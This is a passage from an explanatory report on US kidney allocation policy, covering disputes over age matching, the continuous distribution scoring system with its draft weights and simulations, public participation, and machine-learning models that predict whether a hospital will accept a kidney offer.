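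In August 2011 the committee heard that the plan might violate the Age Discrimination Act, which limits the use of age in federally funded programs, because it treated age as an "arbitrary determinant". After consulting legal experts, the committee dropped age matching on the ground that people might perceive it as discrimination. Age matching never took effect, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

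The compromise kept the priority for the best 20 percent of kidneys and returned the rest to a ranking based mainly on waiting time and antibodies. OPTN projected that the whole package, including the changes for hard-to-match patients, would add 8,380 years of life annually from the same supply of kidneys. The compromise left open whether longevity matching could be extended to more kidneys later.

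EPTS is easier to calculate than LYFT, but it ignores how long the candidate would live on dialysis. In Wolfe's projections, patients under 20 would live an average of 39 years with a transplant, the longest of any age group, and 26 without one, a gain of 13 years. Patients aged 20 to 39 would live only 31 years with a transplant but gain 17. Ranking patients by benefit instead of post-transplant survival would therefore move the older group ahead of the younger one.

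The compromise is also closer to an age limit than it appears. Under the current formula and cutoff, candidates older than about 57 cannot qualify, even if they don't have diabetes, have never had a transplant and have spent almost no time on dialysis.

OPTN could defend this by arguing that age here predicts survival, whereas a 15-year band around the donor's age simply sorts people by birth date. That difference is real, but EPTS does not account for heart health or fitness, so an unusually healthy 60-year-old still has some reason to call the rule arbitrary. The harm is limited because the priority covers only a fifth of kidneys, and Walter's nine years still count for the others.

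### The renewed case for age matching

Giorgakis and colleagues, surgeons at the University of North Carolina, argued in November 2025 that the compromise does too little. In their experience, older patients often decline a kidney because of its high KDPI, which mostly reflects the donor's age. The kidney then goes to a younger patient or is not used, and the older patient stays on the list to compete for a kidney from a younger donor.

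One example is a 75-year-old who has had a transplant before, has spent four years on dialysis and will soon be unfit for surgery. A kidney from a 70-year-old donor with a KDPI of 96 may be that patient's best option. Accepting it would also leave a longer-lasting kidney for someone younger.

Critics also object to EPTS. A 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years of dialysis gets the same score, 36 percent (a raw value of about 1.96), as a 64-year-old who has not started dialysis and is waiting for a first transplant. The 27-year-old may have far more years to gain, but neither candidate has priority for the best kidneys, and the older one can rank higher on waiting time.

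They propose building age into the ranking, revising KDPI and limiting the waiting time that candidates can accumulate before dialysis. The objections of 2011 still apply to ranking by age, and there is another in their own figures. People aged 65 or older made up 21.1 percent of the waiting list in 2021 but only about 11 percent of donors, while those aged 18 to 34 made up 11.4 percent of the list and about 23 percent of donors. Strict matching by age group would give the younger group nearly four times as many donors per candidate as the older group.

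Older patients would fare even worse than these numbers indicate unless hospitals used more kidneys from donors aged 65 or older, most of which now go unused. Giorgakis and colleagues hope that age matching would bring more of them into use. That might let older patients get transplants sooner, while they were still fit enough to benefit. Otherwise, older patients would mainly lose access to kidneys from younger donors.

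An option to receive older kidneys sooner would be easier to defend than a rule that assigned them by age, because patients could refuse. Giorgakis and colleagues say they do not want to limit choice, but they also ask whether there should be "guardrails" against declining suitable offers. The proposed cap on waiting time before dialysis would directly address the complaint about the 68-year-old without using age. It would disadvantage patients who hope to avoid dialysis altogether, the group that benefits most from a transplant.

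### Drinking, children and the Seattle committee

The rules described so far don't depend on whether a patient drinks or has children to support. Patients' families did count in an earlier system for allocating dialysis. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, invented a Teflon tube that let doctors connect the same patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. He had four machines and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of laypeople chose among the eligible patients.

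According to Robinson, the evidence suggests that the committee preferred men with an income and a family to support. Persad and colleagues add that its policy favored churchgoers. Two critics wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", referring to the writer who lived alone by a pond and scorned conventional society.

The case for counting dependents is stronger than that history suggests. Harris begins with one dialysis place and two patients, a friendless widower of 70 and a 40-year-old mother of three young children. Many people would save the mother, and age is only part of the reason. If both patients were 40, her death would still do more harm, and anyone who thinks consequences matter needs a reason to ignore the harm to her children.

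Equal respect would be reason enough to keep a national formula from counting a patient's dependents. If it counted them, a childless patient would have a lower chance of living because of something unrelated to the illness or the treatment. Persad and colleagues warn against writing conventional social values into allocation, and they criticize the Seattle committee's preference for wage earners and people with dependents on this ground. The practical difficulty would also be reason enough. Officials would have to decide whether a dependent parent counts as much as a child, or whether an absent father counts at all, and then investigate each family.

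People often confuse the question of whether drinking makes a transplant less likely to succeed with the question of whether a patient deserves less help because of past behavior. A patient who drank heavily for years and then stopped might have a good prognosis but would still lose out under a rule based on what patients deserve.

Rules for other organs mostly concern the patient's present condition. According to the National Academies, patients who currently abuse alcohol or drugs are ineligible for a liver, and smokers must stop for several months before they can join the list for a heart or lungs. Patients can meet these requirements by changing their behavior, which would be impossible if the rules were meant to punish past behavior.

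Judging who deserves a kidney would require what Persad and colleagues call intrusive and demeaning inquiries into how people have lived. It would also be hard to separate choice from circumstance. Robinson notes that diabetes, obesity and environmental stress contribute to kidney disease and are more common in some communities than others. A penalty for unhealthy living would fall heavily on people who had the fewest healthy options.

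The ranking leaves out conduct and dependents, but they can still affect other parts of the process. Persad and colleagues describe doctors who exaggerated medical obstacles to exclude patients with a poor outlook without openly rationing. Staff who disapprove of a patient's drinking could do the same when a program decides whom to list, and the match run would not show it.

The US ranking rewards one past act, donating an organ while alive. Persad and colleagues defend this exception because donors make a serious sacrifice and there is no surplus of donors. A hospital record can prove the donation, so nobody has to judge the donor's character.

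## Turning values into numerical weights

A committee that accepts several moral principles has to decide how much of one it will give up for another. The current US classes mostly don't allow such trade-offs, since no amount of waiting moves a candidate ahead of someone in a higher class. In December 2018 the OPTN's board approved a different approach for all organs, called continuous distribution, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ scores. Continuous distribution gives each candidate a single score that adds up everything in the candidate's favor. Someone therefore has to decide how many years of waiting a good tissue match or a short journey for the kidney is worth.

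The OPTN's kidney committee published its first outline in 2021 and was still revising its draft numbers when HRSA paused the project in 2025. No patient has received a kidney based on those numbers.

### One score from ten attributes

The committee chose ten attributes, as Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, explains. For each attribute, a rating scale turns a fact about the candidate into a number, usually between 0 and 1. A weight then sets how much a full rating is worth. The composite allocation score is the sum:

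Score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + … + (weight 10 × rating 10)

The weights add up to 1. For each donor, the computer would score every compatible candidate, and the OPO would offer the kidney to the highest scorer first.

| Attribute | Rating |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 1 if the candidate qualifies, otherwise 0 |
| Tissue match at HLA-DR | 1 for no mismatch, 0.7 for one, 0 for two |
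| Longevity matching | 1 if EPTS and KDPI are both 20 or below, otherwise 0 |
| Blood type | Higher for types with more candidates per compatible donor |
| CPRA | Some credit from 90, a steep rise from 99.9, and 1 from 99.99 |
| Past living donor | 1 or 0 |
| Registered before age 18 | 1 or 0 |
| Recent liver, heart or lung recipient | 1 or 0 |
| Waiting time | 0.1 per year, with no upper limit |
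| Proximity to the donor hospital | 1 up to 50 nautical miles, 0.85 at 250, 0.25 at 500, 0 at 5,181 |

The weights can also vary with the donor. The committee considered turning off the priority for children and past living donors when a kidney's KDPI is above 85, because their doctors would rarely accept such a kidney and each refusal takes time.

Some of the rating scales come fairly directly from data. Compared with two mismatches at HLA-DR, having none was associated with a 15.4 percent lower risk of graft failure, and having one with a 10.7 percent lower risk. One mismatch earns a rating of 0.7 because its reduction in risk is about 70 percent of the reduction for none. Other scales depend more on judgment. The committee gave the full rating for waiting time at ten years because 90 percent of candidates had waited less than that. It did not cap the rating there, for the sake of people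 who had struggled even longer to get a transplant.

The system is only partly continuous, because half of its attributes are still all or nothing. The committee tried a smoother scale that would have extended longevity matching beyond the best kidneys. In simulations, this scale reduced transplants for candidates aged 35 to 50 and increased graft failure among older recipients. Public comments were divided, and the committee went back to the existing cutoffs. Ruth, the hypothetical 45-year-old, would therefore still lose her priority for the best kidneys overnight when her EPTS passes 20 percent in about 15 months.

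### Comparing values in pairs

In the fall of 2021 the committee invited the public to take part in a "values prioritization exercise" and held focus groups with patients and OPO staff. Participants compared the attributes two at a time and judged which was more important.

The analytic hierarchy process, a common way to turn such answers into weights, treats each answer as a ratio. Suppose a participant thinks waiting time is twice as important as tissue matching, and tissue matching twice as important as proximity. To be consistent, she should rate waiting time four times as important as proximity, but she says it is only twice as important. For each attribute, the method multiplies together its ratios to all three attributes (including 1 for itself) and takes the cube root. It then scales the results to add up to 1. Her weights would be 0.49 for waiting time, 0.31 for tissue matching and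 0.20 for proximity, a compromise between her conflicting answers.

Calculating the weights is simple, but the question participants answer is hard to interpret. A person who says that waiting time matters more than distance might mean that one extra year on dialysis should outweigh a 500-mile journey, or that ten extra years should. These two views lead to very different rankings of patients. Few participants could have foreseen how their answers would change who received a kidney.

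Another approach is to ask people about outcomes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, a 2026 paper on heart allocation, asks people to trade off six system-wide outcomes, including the average years of life gained per donor and the share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year. These questions are easier to connect with a moral view, but the answers are useful only if analysts can predict the outcomes each rule would produce.

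The kidney and pancreas committees used the public's answers to choose a first set of weights, including adjustments for different kinds of donor. In spring 2022, they sent this set to SRTR for testing. The weights in the 2025 drafts come from a later optimization, so it is hard to tell how much the public's answers still influence them.

### Replaying past years

SRTR tests a proposed rule by simulating past allocation with records of real candidates and donors. Its software takes the donors in turn, ranks the candidates under the proposed rule, and uses a statistical model to predict which program would accept the kidney. The recipient then leaves the simulated list, and other candidates join it or die before the next donor arrives. Analysts then count the deaths and transplants and compare the results for different groups.

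Committees used to search for good rules by trial and error, according to Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. They would simulate a few options, discuss the results for weeks or months, and then ask for another round of simulations. During the decade of work on the current kidney system, they tried well over 30 options, which is very few compared with the number of ways to divide a total weight of 1 among ten attributes.

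A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with the kidney committee to speed up the search. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) report that they cut the time to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model. They simulated 50,000 policies. Simulating one year of each on a single computer would take about nine days at the new speed, compared with about 34 years at the old one. They also built a website where committee members could explore the results and run their own optimizations.

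The MIT group had already used a related method for lungs. Papalexopoulos and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights, simulated each set 20 times, and trained simple models to predict the outcomes directly from the weights. On simulations not used in training, the predictions explained 96 percent of the variation on average. An optimizer could then use these models to find, for example, the weights that would give the fewest deaths if the median lung traveled no more than 175 nautical miles.

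Papalexopoulos and colleagues plotted deaths against travel by repeatedly changing the distance limit and solving the problem again. Allowing lungs to travel farther reduced deaths considerably at first, then made less and less difference. The curve began to flatten at a proximity weight of about 10 percent, which the lung committee chose. Members could see from the curve what they would gain or lose by raising or lowering the weight, but they still had to decide how much extra travel was worth accepting to prevent a death.

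Faults in a simulator also affect the results of any optimizer that uses it. The acceptance model assumes that hospitals will respond to offers as they did under the old rule, although a new rule may change their behavior. Forecasts can also differ widely. The MIT group predicted that the lung policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 percent, while SRTR, using more recent patients and an updated simulator, predicted about 40 percent.

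The kidney simulator also left out non-use. SRTR first presented a way to include it in November 2024, after testing nine combinations of models. The best combination slightly underestimated how many kidneys would go unused, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice. The optimization that produced the draft weights had no goal for non-use.

### Goals to pursue and limits to respect

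For the draft kidney policies, the committee gave the optimizer six quantities to minimize: deaths on the waiting list, graft failures within a year, and differences in transplant rates by blood type, geography, race and sex. An optimizer usually cannot minimize all six at once, because reducing one may increase another.

The committee also required that children, candidates with a CPRA of 99.9 or more, and candidates with blood type B receive at least as many transplants as in a simulation of the current policy. The average time that recipients had waited could not fall either. That average falls if kidneys go to newcomers while the people who have waited longest stay on the list.

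Four draft policies, named A2 to D2, differ in two further limits. Under A2, the median distance kidneys travel could not rise above its current level, and transplants for candidates with an EPTS of 20 or below could not fall. Under D2, the median distance could rise by up to 25 percent, and transplants for the low-EPTS group could fall by up to 3 percent. The limits in B2 and C2 lie between these.

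The limit for highly sensitized candidates reflects a choice about whom to protect. According to SRTR, the committee said in July 2023 that it could tolerate slightly less access for candidates with a CPRA between 99.5 and 99.9 if that made their chances more like everyone else's, but it would not accept a reduction for those above 99.9. The first CPRA scale had reduced access for candidates above 99.9 in every simulation, so the MIT group designed the steeper scale in the table above.

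Most of these limits use current policy as the baseline. This protects patients from sudden losses, and until September 2023 the project's main aim was to move to a points system with as little disruption as possible. But it also preserves the results of earlier compromises, whether or not they were fair. For example, if type B candidates receive too few kidneys today, a limit that prevents any further fall does not correct the shortfall.

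### The draft weights

Temple gives the weights for all four policies. The table shows the two policies whose weights differ most. For each attribute, it also shows how many years of waiting would add as much to a candidate's score as a full rating.

| Attribute | A2 weight | D2 weight | A2, years of waiting | D2, years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.096 | 0.096 | 25 | 19 |
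| Tissue match at HLA-DR | 0.010 | 0.030 | 3 | 6 |
| Longevity matching | 0.055 | 0.042 | 14 | 8 |
| Blood type | 0.093 | 0.093 | 24 | 18 |
| CPRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 103 | 78 |
| Past living donor | 0.096 | 0.096 | 25 | 19 |
| Registered before age 18 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 26 | 20 |
| Recent liver, heart or lung recipient | 0.032 | 0.032 | 8 | 6 |
| Waiting time | 0.039 | 0.051 | 10 | 10 |
| Proximity | 0.079 | 0.059 | 20 | 12 |

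Suppose two candidates differ only in the distance from the donor to their hospitals, which is 50 nautical miles for one and 500 for the other. Their proximity ratings are 1 and 0.25. Under A2, the nearer candidate gains 0.75 × 0.079, or about 0.059. Ten years of waiting adds 0.039, or 0.0039 a year, so the farther candidate would need about 15 more years of waiting to catch up. Under D2, the difference in distance is worth about 0.044 and each year of waiting 0.0051, so the farther candidate would need about nine more years.

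The committee decided that kidneys should travel no farther than they do now, and the optimizer found weights that would keep them within that limit. Those weights made 450 miles count as much as 15 years of waiting, a trade-off the committee did not have to choose itself. When the limit was looser, the optimizer reduced the weight on proximity and put most of the difference into waiting time and tissue matching. A patient who objected to the 15 years would in effect be objecting to the travel limit, but few patients would recognize it as the cause.

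The new scale softens the current boundary at 250 miles. If Walter, the hypothetical 62-year-old with nine years of dialysis, moved from a hospital 250 miles from the donor to one 251 miles away, he would lose the equivalent of about 18 days of waiting under A2 and far more under the current rule.

Four candidates from the earlier example show how the rest of the score works. Sofia is 12 and has waited a year. Ruth and Martin have each waited three years; Ruth has a low EPTS, and Martin has no mismatch at HLA-DR. All four have the same blood type and attend the same hospital, so the scores below omit those two attributes.

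| Candidate | A2, KDPI 15 | D2, KDPI 15 | A2, KDPI 60 | D2, KDPI 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Ruth | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Walter | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Martin | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

Sofia now ranks first for both kidneys. Under the current classes she ranks last for the one with a KDPI of 60, but the committee planned to extend priority for children to kidneys with a KDPI of up to 85, partly because some small, young donors who would suit a child have scores above 34.

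Ruth still ranks ahead of Walter for the better kidney. If he had waited 12 years instead of nine, he would pass her under D2 but not under A2. Under the current classes, Ruth would stay ahead however long he waited.

The table omits Elena (CPRA of 98, two years of waiting) because her score depends on the shape of the CPRA curve. Under A2, she would rank above Walter if the curve gave her a rating of about 0.07 or more. She is currently in a much higher class than Walter for both kidneys, so a small change to one part of the curve could decide whether she keeps that advantage.

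### Why a weight does not show how much a value matters

D2 gives waiting time more weight than A2, yet it almost eliminates Walter's lead over Martin. Walter's six extra years are worth about 0.031 under D2, but Martin's tissue match is worth 0.030, three times its value under A2. The remaining difference equals about six weeks of waiting, and because the published weights are rounded to three decimal places, rounding error could reverse the order. How much Walter's waiting helps him depends on the weights of all the other factors on which he and his rivals might differ.

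An attribute's influence on the ranking also depends on how many candidates differ on it, so the weights alone don't show how much the committee cares about each attribute. Under A2, CPRA has ten times the weight of waiting time, but candidates with no antibodies or a moderate CPRA get little or nothing from it, so it does little to separate them. Waiting time differs for almost everyone, and for a kidney of average quality it decides most of the order among adults who have the same blood type, live equally far away and have no special priority.

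The size of a weight also depends on the scale used for its factor. If the committee had given the full rating for waiting at 20 years instead of ten, it would have had to double the published weight to keep patients in the same order. The weight for longevity matching is limited in a different way, because it has no effect on kidneys with a KDPI above 20.

Raising a weight can also eventually stop having much effect. For lungs, an informal analysis by UNOS had suggested that children needed a weight of 30 percent to rank consistently ahead of adults. Papalexopoulos and colleagues found that a weight of about 10 percent would maintain children's existing transplant rate and that the rate leveled off at 15 to 20 percent, so a higher weight would have looked more generous without giving children many more transplants.

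Publishing the weights still improves transparency, because outsiders can recalculate a score and challenge it. But patients would learn more from exchange rates, such as the years of waiting that offset a longer journey, and from forecasts of how many people in each group would get a transplant. An attendee at an OPTN regional meeting asked whether small differences in score mean anything and whether grouping similar candidates would be better. Grouping would restore some of the boundaries that continuous distribution aims to remove, though Walter and Martin's near tie under D2 shows why someone might want it.

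Another limitation of a sum of fixed weights, according to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), is that it scores each candidate without regard to who else is waiting. If a kidney suits both an ordinary candidate and a very hard-to-match one, it goes to whichever has more points, even if several more kidneys that would suit the first are likely to arrive that week. The paper proposes rules that adapt to the makeup of the waiting list. These rules might use organs better, but they would be harder to explain to a patient whose priority changed because other people had joined or left the list.

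### Rewarding hospitals that say yes

In September 2023 the OPTN's board directed the committee to add new goals to the project, such as reducing the number of unused kidneys. The committee responded with several possible changes to the score, including a "likelihood of acceptance" attribute that would give candidates more points if their transplant program had often accepted similar kidneys. The committee could limit the attribute to kidneys that are hard to place.

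The argument for the attribute is that offering a kidney first to the programs most likely to accept it could reduce refusals and time on ice. The OPTN already has software that tracks which kinds of kidneys each program accepts.

But the attribute would change a patient's rank because of decisions the patient did not make and may not know about. Even at a weight of 0.032, the same as the priority for recent recipients of other organs, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings would equal about eight years of waiting under A2. Two people with identical medical histories could be that far apart because their surgeons had different attitudes to risk. Patients with the money and information to choose a hospital could register at one with a high rating, while others would have to stay where they were.

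The committee also worried that the effect would reinforce itself. Programs that accept many kidneys would get more offers, transplant more of them and strengthen their records further, while a cautious program that wanted to change would rarely get the chance. Some members thought showing programs what they were missing might encourage them to accept more. That could work for a program that is cautious out of habit, but not for one that lacks the staff to care for patients with more complicated recoveries.

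Under the federal Final Rule, allocation also must not depend on where a candidate is listed, except as far as other aims require, such as avoiding waste. Giving weight to a program's acceptance record would make allocation depend on where a candidate is listed. To defend the attribute, the OPTN would need evidence that it saves kidneys from going to waste and that a less unequal method could not save as many. The committee was tentatively interested in discussing the attribute further and planned to involve the OPTN's ethics committee.

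Another proposal would offer hard-to-place kidneys first to candidates who had waited less, reversing the usual priority. Supporters call this "dealing from the bottom of the deck". People at the top of the list will soon have a good chance of a better kidney, so they have reason to decline a weak one, and long years of dialysis may have left them less able to cope with it. Someone who has just joined the list might gain more by accepting. The committee worried that people in the middle could lose priority for weak kidneys without being near the front for good ones, and it said such a dramatic change would need broad support.

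Committee members rejected a proposal to give children more points the closer they were to the donor. They thought priority among children should depend on fairness, and the kidneys that children receive are seldom at risk of going unused. The committee therefore did not treat efficiency as a reason to change every part of the score.

### The project on hold

HRSA paused the work in 2025 after reviewing how often organs went to patients out of the ranked order. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the OPTN was to finish correcting the problem before resuming related work on continuous distribution. In January 2026, HRSA and the OPTN's board were still reviewing three draft proposals from the group working on the corrections. HRSA does not appear to have lifted the pause since, and the classes still determine who gets the first offer of a kidney.

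Other changes at the OPTN may slow a restart. HRSA's *Building a Better Transplant System* reports that some committee activities stopped temporarily in 2026 while the agency moved committee support to a new contractor. Work on hearts was also incomplete; *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* notes that the OPTN had not proposed weights for them by early 2026.

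The US has used continuous distribution only for lungs, starting on March 9, 2023. Allocation out of sequence rose afterward, and the OPTN invited comments until July 3, 2026, on changes meant to place lungs more efficiently and improve compliance, according to HRSA. The board also made emergency changes to the lung score in 2026. The simulator could not predict a change in behavior like the rise in out-of-sequence allocation because it assumed that people would act as they had before, though the rise does not prove that the weights caused the problem.

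In February 2026, patient groups complained in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that nobody had confirmed when changes to the lung score would take effect, which left candidates unsure how their scores would be affected. The groups were also concerned about how officials were handling the lung committee's unanimous recommendations. Being able to revise a score quickly helps officials fix problems, but patients' priority may change before they understand why.

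### What public participation changed

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) examines how the OPTN developed the 2014 kidney rules over about a decade. He finds much to admire and much to criticize in the process. In his account, it combined public participation with transparency, forecasts of each proposal's effects, and audits of the results.

Consultation did change the outcome, since objections from patients and others helped to defeat Life Years From Transplant. The forecasts were essential to this because they let anyone understand what the statistical model would do to older patients' chances, even though few people could have judged the model itself. In Dallas, Clive Grawe could object to that result without proposing a formula of his own.

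The participants did not represent everyone affected. Many at the Dallas meeting were transplant professionals, and taking part was easiest for people who already knew about the process and had time to travel. Patients with kidney failure whose doctors had never mentioned a transplant were unlikely to be there, although they have as much stake in the rules as anyone on the waiting list.

Experts also kept control of most of the design. SRTR's analysts chose the data and built the models, and the committee decided which alternatives to simulate. Outsiders could object to what they saw but had little power to get a different option tested. The committee, for example, limited EPTS to four characteristics.

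Continuous distribution brought the public in earlier, through the 2021 exercise, and gave committee members better tools. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that optimization lets people contribute where their views are most valuable, by choosing the outcomes they want instead of guessing at the weights. That is a good argument for the method, but for kidneys, committee members, rather than the public, had access to the website and set the limits. OPTN committees include patients and donor families as well as clinicians, though a patient who serves for years alongside surgeons may come to see the problem differently from other patients.

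The comments on the January 2025 update came mainly from institutions. HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) lists 15 comments for the last six days of the comment period, and only one came from an individual. Most of the rest came from hospitals, professional associations, and the OPTN's own committees and regional meetings. Many discussed how to define a kidney that is hard to place, how much the changes would cost, or which programs should get faster offers. None of the 15, as published there, debated whether distance should be worth 15 years of waiting or nine.

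One attendee at a regional meeting thought the proposal closely resembled Life Years From Transplant. The comparison is weak, because longer expected life makes up only a small part of the total in the draft weights and counts only for the best fifth of kidneys. But the comment shows how hard it was to tell from the paper what the new score would do. A forecast of transplants by age, like the one that alarmed people in 2007, would have made this clearer than a table of weights.

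The one individual, Emma Roberts, was waiting for a transplant. She begged the OPTN to move the project forward because it had worked on the proposal for years "while patients continue to wait". Her complaint is a serious objection to the idea that more participation is always better. People who die on the list during a long consultation gain nothing from a fairer rule, so officials should reserve public debate for the choices that matter most.

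Professionals may not make those choices as the public would. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* argues that their judgments sometimes, but not always, reflect what patients and the public expect of a fair system. The limits given to the optimizer would have been a good subject for public consultation. People can say whether kidneys should travel 25 percent farther to help those who have waited longer, even if they don't understand a rating scale. Their answer would have affected the ranking more directly than a judgment that waiting is "more important" than distance.

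## Tools that advise on accepting or declining a kidney

A high rank gets a patient an offer, but the patient receives the kidney only if the transplant program accepts it. The federal Final Rule preserves each program's right to decline. Several kinds of software now affect that choice. Some predict outcomes for the patient or the kidney, others predict what hospitals will do, and filters decline offers before a doctor sees them.

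### The decision

A surgeon or kidney specialist often receives a kidney offer at night and must decide whether to accept it for a named patient, using the donor's record and perhaps a biopsy result. *Decision Support Tools in Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation* (White, Cutting and colleagues, 2025) lists what the doctor must judge, including whether the kidney will last long enough for this patient and whether the patient can safely wait for a better one. Everyone will know if the doctor wrongly accepts a kidney and it fails early. A patient whose doctor wrongly declines stays on dialysis, and if that patient dies two years later, probably no one will trace the death to the decision.

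A hospital's yes to an organ offer is usually provisional. According to UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices*, hospitals that enter a "provisional yes" later decline the organ about 70 percent of the time. Hospitals declined kidneys and most other organs slightly more often when the offer arrived between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Fatigue may play a part, but surgical teams and test results are also harder to get at night.

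US hospitals differ about 16-fold in how quickly their listed patients receive a transplant. Local supply and patients' health explain some of this difference, but doctors also disagree about whether to accept similar kidneys. In *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, Berry, Görgülü and Tunç cite research by Green and colleagues showing that acceptance varies between hospitals, and between clinicians at the same hospital, even after adjustment for organ quality.

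Individual doctors are not consistent either. In July 2022, UNOS researchers sent simulated offers to 57 surgeons and kidney specialists, ten a week for two weeks. Two offers in the second week repeated offers from the first, with only the names changed. For each repeated offer, about 20 percent of the doctors changed their answer, and four doctors changed both answers. Some changed from accepting to declining and others from declining to accepting, so the doctors had not simply become stricter. They may take more care over real offers, when a patient's life depends on the answer.

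Membership in an allocation network may matter less. *Factors influencing the acceptance of deceased donor kidney transplant offers in children*, a 2026 survey, presented hypothetical cases to specialists in children's kidney disease and found that those inside and outside Eurotransplant made similar decisions. The odds ratio for rejecting an offer was 1.06, but the confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.96 means a sizable difference is still possible.

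### What happens to patients after a refusal

In *Outcomes for Patients With a Deceased Donor Kidney Offer*, Mohan, Yu and colleagues followed 180,039 US adults who joined the transplant waiting list between 2015 and 2022 and received at least one offer. They counted only offers of kidneys that some hospital eventually transplanted.

| Outcome by the end of 2022 | Share of patients | Median number of offers | Median days from first offer to outcome |
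|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant from a deceased donor | 37.7% | 14 | 231 |
| Transplant from a living donor | 14.7% | 9 | 199 |
| Died waiting | 7.4% | 25 | 681 |
| Removed from the list | 12.7% | 22 | 799 |
| Still waiting | 27.5% | 42 | 569 |

Half of the patients who died had received 25 or more offers of kidneys that went to other people, and in most cases the patient never knew about the offers.

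Most of the patients who died did not die for lack of an offer, but the figures do not show that the refusals caused the deaths. They had spent about three times as long on the list after their first offer as patients who received a deceased donor's kidney, so they had more time to accumulate offers. They were also sicker. Two-thirds had diabetes, compared with 39 percent of those recipients, and some of the kidneys may have been wrong for them. To measure the harm of a refusal, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose doctors gave different answers to similar offers.

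The count may even be too low. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, an earlier study with the same restriction, points out that many unused kidneys were probably transplantable too. It also notes that patients themselves decline offers, often without having received a good explanation of the risks of waiting.

Doctors now have far more offers to consider. Mohan and colleagues put the national total at 7.9 million in 2015 and 29.3 million in 2022, including offers of kidneys that nobody used. For kidneys that were eventually transplanted, the median hospital rose from 296 offers a year to 6,050, or about 17 a day. The share of transplanted kidneys that went to the first patient on the match run fell from 24 percent in 2019 to 16 percent in 2022. The number of offers is the main practical argument for software that sorts them.

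### Predicting whether a hospital will accept

If an OPO knew in advance which hospitals would accept a kidney, it could skip the others and save hours of cold time. In *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026) from UNOS and Microsoft tested how well software can predict this, using 14.2 million offers made between 2015 and June 2022. The inputs were facts about the donor and the candidate, such as the donor's age and creatinine and the candidate's CPRA and years on dialysis. The team left out the candidate's place on the match run because they wanted to find willing hospitals regardless of rank.

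They compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with several machine-learning methods. XGBoost performed best. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained the models on earlier offers and tested them on offers from the most recent year.

The simple model had a c-statistic of 0.83, but this is misleading here because hospitals decline about 105 offers for every one they accept. A model can rank most pairs of accepted and declined offers correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it predicts an acceptance. Martinez and colleagues therefore preferred average precision, which summarizes how often the predicted acceptances are real. Random guessing would score about 0.01. The simple model scored 0.065 and XGBoost 0.091, and adding transport data, such as the number of nearby airports, raised XGBoost's score to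 0.094.

Suppose OPOs make 10,600 offers and hospitals accept 100 of them. If the XGBoost model is set to find ten of the 100 acceptances, it will flag about 48 offers, 38 of which hospitals will refuse.

The model was also less accurate for some groups of patients. When it predicted an acceptance, it was right 40 percent of the time for white candidates and 26 percent for Black candidates, although hospitals accepted offers for the two groups at almost the same rate. It identified none of the accepted offers for children. An OPO that relied on it might place some kidneys faster but would pass over patients whom the ranking deliberately puts first. Martinez and colleagues conclude that such models are not ready for clinical use. They suggest instead predicting whether any hospital will accept a kidney early in the match run, which could help an OPO decide when to use expedited placement.

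SRTR already uses acceptance models for a different purpose, which is to compare each hospital with an average program. It estimates how many of the hospital's offers an average program would have accepted, and compares that with the number the hospital accepted. This requires the model to be accurate over thousands of offers, but not for each one. The "likelihood of acceptance" points that the kidney committee considered would also have depended on hospitals' past behavior.

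### Predicting whether a kidney will go unused

The Probability of Delay or Discard (PODD) model estimates the chance that a kidney will go unused or be badly delayed. Dorry Segev's group at NYU Langone Health built it from national registry data. According to Koivu, Azarfar and colleagues (2026), in *2024 transplant AI symposium*, it has a c-statistic of about 0.87 and is available as an online calculator. (Their table calls it a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, but their text attaches that method to another of the group's tools.)

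KDPI has a c-statistic of only 0.60. PODD does better, partly because its task is easier. It predicts what doctors will decide from information they can see, whereas KDPI predicts how well a kidney will work years after transplant. A high PODD means that hospitals tend to refuse similar kidneys, but it doesn't show whether they are right to.

Koivu and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of hospitals never transplanted a kidney with a PODD above 0.6, and that 35 percent of offers of these kidneys went to hospitals that never accepted one. Those offers took up time and had almost no chance of success. Offering these kidneys sooner to the hospitals that use them could reduce waste, but patients at other hospitals would lose the chance of an offer.

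Berry and colleagues predict how many offers a kidney will need before someone accepts it. They used data on 16,408 donors from 2018 and 2019, including donor characteristics and averages for the candidates offered each kidney. Their best model, a random survival forest, correctly ordered about 88 percent of kidney pairs. They then simulated a system in which an OPO offers a kidney to a batch of patients at once, with one deadline, and the model sets the batch size. In the simulation, the average delay fell from 17.4 hours to 1.6.

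That result probably overstates how well the method works. Which candidates are offered a kidney depends on how far down the list it goes, so averages taken over them may reveal part of the outcome being predicted. An OPO would have to make the prediction before the offers went out. The data also predate the 2021 distance rule, and nobody has yet tried the system on real offers.

### Predicting survival with this kidney and without it

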